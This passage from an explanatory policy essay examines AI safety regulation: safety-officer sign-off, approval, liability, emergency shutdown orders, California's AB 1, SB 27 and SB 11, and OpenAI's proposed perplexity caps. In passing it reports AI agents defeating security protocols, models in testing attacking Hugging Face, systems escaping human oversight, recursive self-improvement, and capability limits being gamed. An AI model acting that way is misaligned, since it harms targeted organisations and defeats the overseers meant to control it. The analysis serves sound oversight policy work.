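Safety officers would have a similar problem, since the developer would employ them. A company could appoint someone agreeable, or dismiss an officer who refused to sign and look for another. The law could make this harder by requiring the company to report every refusal to a regulator and to give each new officer the previous one's written reasons. An officer who signed after reading that a test had failed could not easily plead ignorance later.

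The officer could also become a scapegoat. Managers might withhold a bad result, let her sign and then blame her when something goes wrong. She would need a right to see all the test records, and the managers would need to face penalties for misleading her.

All of this depends on a law that forbids release without the signature. If a developer could release the model anyway, an officer who refused to sign would be in much the same position as Coxon.

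## Whether some risks need limits, liability and the power to stop

If the law required a safety officer's signature, a company couldn't release a model that the officer considered dangerous. But the company would still choose the tests, and its staff might already be using the model while the officer read the results. Some people therefore want governments to set limits themselves, make developers pay for harm and have the power to stop a model.

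### The argument from speed

The case for these powers rests on harm that is fast or irreversible. It has five premises:

1. Some AI systems could soon cause harm that nobody can undo, such as mass deaths.
2. The harm could come within hours or days of the first clear warning, or without any warning.
3. Information protects people only when someone acts on it, which usually takes weeks or years.
4. Competition keeps developers from holding back on their own.
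5. Officials can identify dangerous systems well enough for limits to prevent more harm than they cause.

If all five are true, an honest and well-audited developer could publish an accurate warning that nobody has time to use.

The evidence is strongest that outside reactions are slow. California took months to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and New York City weakly enforced its hiring law. The evidence about competition is also fairly good, since Anthropic gave its rivals' progress as a reason for dropping its general promise to pause. In *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, White quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who supports new limits, as saying of basic safety practices that "nobody has the time, and companies are not willing to risk falling behind".

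People disagree much more about how large and how sudden the harm could be. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, and to AI agents defeating security protocols. None of these incidents was a disaster, but they make one more plausible. Many of the fastest scenarios depend on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when an AI will outperform human AI researchers. Their median dates are in 2027, the earliest in May. These are personal forecasts by people who want to slow AI development.

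The fifth premise is the hardest to establish, because someone can accept the other four and still think officials would stop the wrong models.

Biased hiring tools don't fit the argument well. They cause harm gradually, and courts can order at least some compensation. A clear rule and competent inspectors would probably protect applicants without emergency powers.

### Approval before use

Under an approval system, a company can't sell or use a product until an authority agrees. In 1960 a drug company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing the application, kept asking for better evidence of safety. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. Kelsey hadn't known this would happen, but she could protect people because the company had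 to supply the evidence and couldn't sell the drug in the meantime.

Minimum standards are less restrictive than requiring approval, since a company that meets them can go ahead without asking permission. Under the EU AI Act, most vendors of high-risk systems will assess for themselves whether they meet its requirements.

Approval also delays safe products. Suppose an authority reviews 50 models a year, and once every ten years one of them would cause a disaster. The authority's tests catch 90% of dangerous models but also delay 10% of safe ones, which costs $200 million per delayed model. Approval would cost about $1 billion a year and prevent one disaster about every 11 years, so it would be worthwhile if a disaster did more than about $11 billion of damage. A pandemic could easily do that much damage, but a biased hiring tool almost certainly couldn't. If the tests caught only 10% of dangerous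 models, a disaster would have to do more than about $100 billion of damage for approval to be worthwhile. The case for approval therefore depends heavily on how good the tests are, and frontier developers and their auditors still disagree about what the tests can show.

### Liability after harm

Liability makes a company pay for the damage it causes. Under a negligence rule, victims must show that the company was careless. Under strict liability, they only have to show that its product or activity harmed them.

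The prospect of paying for an accident can make a company more careful. For example, a developer might have a 1% chance of causing a $500 million accident this year, and could halve that chance with a $2 million safeguard. The safeguard reduces its expected damages by $2.5 million, so it's worth buying. But if the developer has only $100 million, it can't lose more than that. The safeguard then saves it only $500,000 on average, and a company that cared only about money wouldn't buy it.

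Compulsory insurance could fix much of this problem. An insurer that had to cover the full $500 million would have a reason to inspect the developer and charge it less if it bought the safeguard. But insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes, so some might refuse to offer cover. The American nuclear industry had a similar problem, and since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has provided for private insurance backed by further protection for very large accidents. Operators now share the cost of an accident that exceeds one plant's insurance, which gives them a reason to care about each other's safety, although the law caps what the industry owes.

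Proving causation is easy in some cases and very hard in others. Hugging Face knows whose models attacked it because OpenAI has said so. After a biological attack, investigators might find that the attacker had used two AI models, a textbook and a university course. Each developer could argue that the attacker would have succeeded without its model. A law could help victims by requiring developers to keep records of use, and to disprove causation if their records are missing.

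Some harms, such as the deaths of millions of people, are also too large for any developer to compensate. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, liability gives it no further reason to prevent a bigger one. Liability works better for harms a company can afford, such as discrimination by hiring tools, where employers often have records of the people they rejected.

SB 53 created no new liability for harm, but White reports that California's proposals for 2027 include a bill on developer liability. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) also describes a proposal for criminal penalties when a developer's systems escape human oversight. The threat of prison might deter executives whose company can easily afford a fine. It might also discourage staff from looking for escapes or reporting them, so lawmakers should consider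 protecting people who report promptly.

### Emergency orders

An emergency order can stop harm that is already under way, but only if officials are willing to issue one. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration then estimated internally that the aircraft could have about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency had the power to ground the fleet, but it warned pilots and let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and the agency grounded the fleet three days later.

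An emergency law for AI should settle in advance what triggers an order, who can issue one at any hour, and how a company can challenge it afterwards. Officials would also need milder options than a shutdown. Pausing a model in training mostly loses the developer time and money, but hospitals may depend on a model already in use. It might be safer to cut off that model's internet access or make the developer go back to the previous version. These measures don't work once people have downloaded a model, so any effective check on downloadable models has to come before release.

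### California's proposals

On 18 November 2026, California released recommendations that Newsom had ordered in September. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared them after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists these main proposals:

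- the state sets baseline safety standards, instead of leaving this to companies
- independent testers check models throughout training, development and deployment
- companies report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for shutting down their models
- the state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- the state can cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement

Some of these ideas appeared in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required operators of large computer clusters to be able to shut down the training of an advanced model. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a proposed amendment would have added outside audits from 2028. Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra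 Pledges January Action* (2026).

On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would turn many of the recommendations into law by amending SB 53. The table compares the two. It uses the summary in her office's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) and details from Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), a commentary that endorses the bill.

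| | SB 53 (in force) | AB 1 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation that brings a model under the law | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Who counts as a large developer | Revenue above $500 million a year | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier research and development |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
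| Risk assessment | Large developers publish a summary by release | Required before internal use and before release |
| Outside checks | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state to large developers |
| Emergency orders | None | The state can suspend training, use or release |

Counting spending instead of revenue would cover a company that has raised billions of dollars from investors but hasn't sold anything yet. Requiring an assessment before internal use deals with a more serious gap, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Bauer-Kahan's office doesn't mention companies needing the state's permission before they use a model, so AB 1 seems closer to a minimum standard with a power to stop than to a licence.

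The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days, so a report within 24 hours might have let the state step in before it ended. But a developer can't report an attack it hasn't noticed, so the deadline would be much more useful if developers also had to monitor models during testing, a requirement OpenAI has asked for.

Having the state assign evaluators follows the main lesson of the Gujarat experiment, though it will also matter who pays them.

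### Slowing development down

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced the same day, would limit how quickly the biggest developers can improve their models. Lifland and colleagues explain that it would apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year and have trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations. From 1 April 2027, such a company could use only a certain percentage of its computing power for frontier research and development. It would also have to wait a set period after a model's last update before using that model to automate AI research. During the wait, it could still sell the model to customers or use it for safety work. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait.

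The waiting period would matter most if AI took over the research. Suppose each model needed a month to design its successor. Without a wait, a company could get through 12 generations in a year, but with a three-month wait before each model started work, it could get through only three. If each generation took nine months to design, the same wait would slow the company by a quarter. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, because the company could keep working with its older models.

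SB 27 would also require monthly public reports on how developers divide their computing power between research, customers and reducing risks. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could further limit the pace of development or require developers to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that these measures would first require certain findings, for example that AI is advancing too fast for developers to control their systems.

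Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they think it might gain a year at best. They also found several ways around it. Models trained with less than 10^25 operations would be exempt from the waiting period, and training methods are improving so fast that a new model below that threshold could outperform older models above it. A developer might also let a start-up use its model for the research and then get the results back. Independent checks of the monthly reports wouldn't begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap starts. Until then the regulator couldn't audit the figures itself, so the cap would depend largely on what companies chose to report.

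SB 11, a simpler and stricter bill from Senator Jerry McNerney, would temporarily ban the development of recursive self-improvement. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes it as part of a package that also includes safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. A ban avoids arguments about percentages, but someone still has to define what it covers. If an AI writes 90% of the code for its successor and an engineer approves each change, the company could claim that a human is still in charge.

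Lawmakers introduced all three bills on the first day of the new session. The legislature's work starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, and the bills may change a lot before any vote. SB 27's April start date is ambitious because a California law normally takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of each house votes to treat it as urgent.

### Limits on what models can do

OpenAI has proposed that developers limit capabilities directly. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and go past each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they wanted to use perplexity to measure how far AI exceeds human ability, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

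Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

Perplexity = 1 ÷ the average probability the model gives to each correct next word

The average here is a geometric mean. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A model that gives each correct word 20% has a perplexity of 5, so a lower score is better. The measure is attractive because it is a single number and developers already use it in training.

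Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks. A company could use this method to make a model much better at breaking into computers, and therefore more dangerous, but the model would stay under the limit because it had not become any better at predicting text.

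These objections are strong, even though Kaplan works for a competitor. A workable limit would probably need to combine several measures, including testing directly for dangerous abilities with tests that companies haven't seen in advance. It would also need to be legally binding, since a company could leave a voluntary agreement when a rival pulled ahead. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that industry standards "aren't enough on their own" and that governments would need to define safe limits in law in 2027.

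### What could go wrong

California's bills, like OpenAI's proposal, rely on weak measures of danger. SB 27 would let each developer choose how to count its computing operations, and Lifland and colleagues expect companies to pick the method that makes their research share look smallest. The state could prescribe one method and remove the exemption for smaller models. Emergency orders depend less on measurement, because officials can respond to what a model has done.

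Large companies might also use the rules to keep out competitors. Mowshowitz replies that the bills' meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier developers, so they would put those developers at a disadvantage. That is a good answer for small start-ups, but a cap on the percentage of chips a company can use for research could still favour the market leader. Suppose the leader has a million chips and uses 60% of them for research, while a challenger has 200,000 and uses 90% to catch up. A 50% cap would reduce the leader's research chips from 600,000 to 500,000 and the challenger's from 180,000 to 100,000. The leader's advantage would grow from about 3:1 to 5:1. A cap that tightened as companies got bigger would reduce this problem.

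California may not have enough experts to use these powers well. The Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and even the European Commission started with a small model evaluation unit. Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing expertise, and AB 1 has a section on a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center. But without money and competitive salaries, the state could have the power to shut down a model and nobody confident enough to use it. The state could also shut down a harmless model, which is a reason to make emergency orders expire quickly unless a court or a second panel of experts confirms them.

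The draft Great American AI Act could override much of this, because it might conflict with California's rules on testing and controlling models. California can't resolve that conflict by itself, and Newsom has asked Congress to adopt the state's approach or treat it as a minimum. Some federal lawmakers would go further. A September bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

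Development could also move elsewhere. According to Newsom's executive order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, which gives the state unusual influence. Companies would find it hard to move thousands of researchers, but they could move some of their computing or research more easily. California also can't slow a developer in China. If Californian companies were nine months ahead and the rules delayed them by three, they would lose a third of their lead. Whether the delay was worthwhile would depend on how they used the extra time and whether other countries agreed to similar limits. Lifland and colleagues want SB 27 mainly to gain time for safety research and for federal and international agreements, and don't treat it as a lasting solution.

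### Measuring the time to act

Researchers could test the premise about speed by comparing how quickly harm follows a warning with how quickly anyone responds. Disclosure leaves enough time if

time from warning to harm > time to report + time to decide + time to stop the system

Suppose a developer sees a warning 60 hours before any serious damage. If it reports within 24 hours, officials decide in 12 and the developer shuts the model down in 6, the response takes at most 42 hours, leaving at least 18 to spare. With the 15 days SB 53 allows for most reports, the warning would probably reach officials far too late.

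An investigator could start with the losses of control described in California's complaint against OpenAI and record, for each one, when the agent first broke a rule, when the company noticed, when anyone outside found out, who stopped the agent and when the damage occurred. If outsiders usually had weeks to respond, disclosure and a competent regulator might be enough for that kind of incident. If the damage usually came within hours, even a report made within an hour might be too late, so the law should require controls that stop a model automatically.

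These cases were all much smaller than a catastrophe, so they can't show how quickly one would happen. The state could learn more from unannounced drills, in which an evaluator simulates an escape and times everyone's response from the first alarm to the shutdown. For recursive self-improvement, the most useful figure would be how long each generation of models takes to produce the next. If that time fell from nine months to one while officials still needed six months to agree on a limit, they would have to agree on it before the acceleration started.
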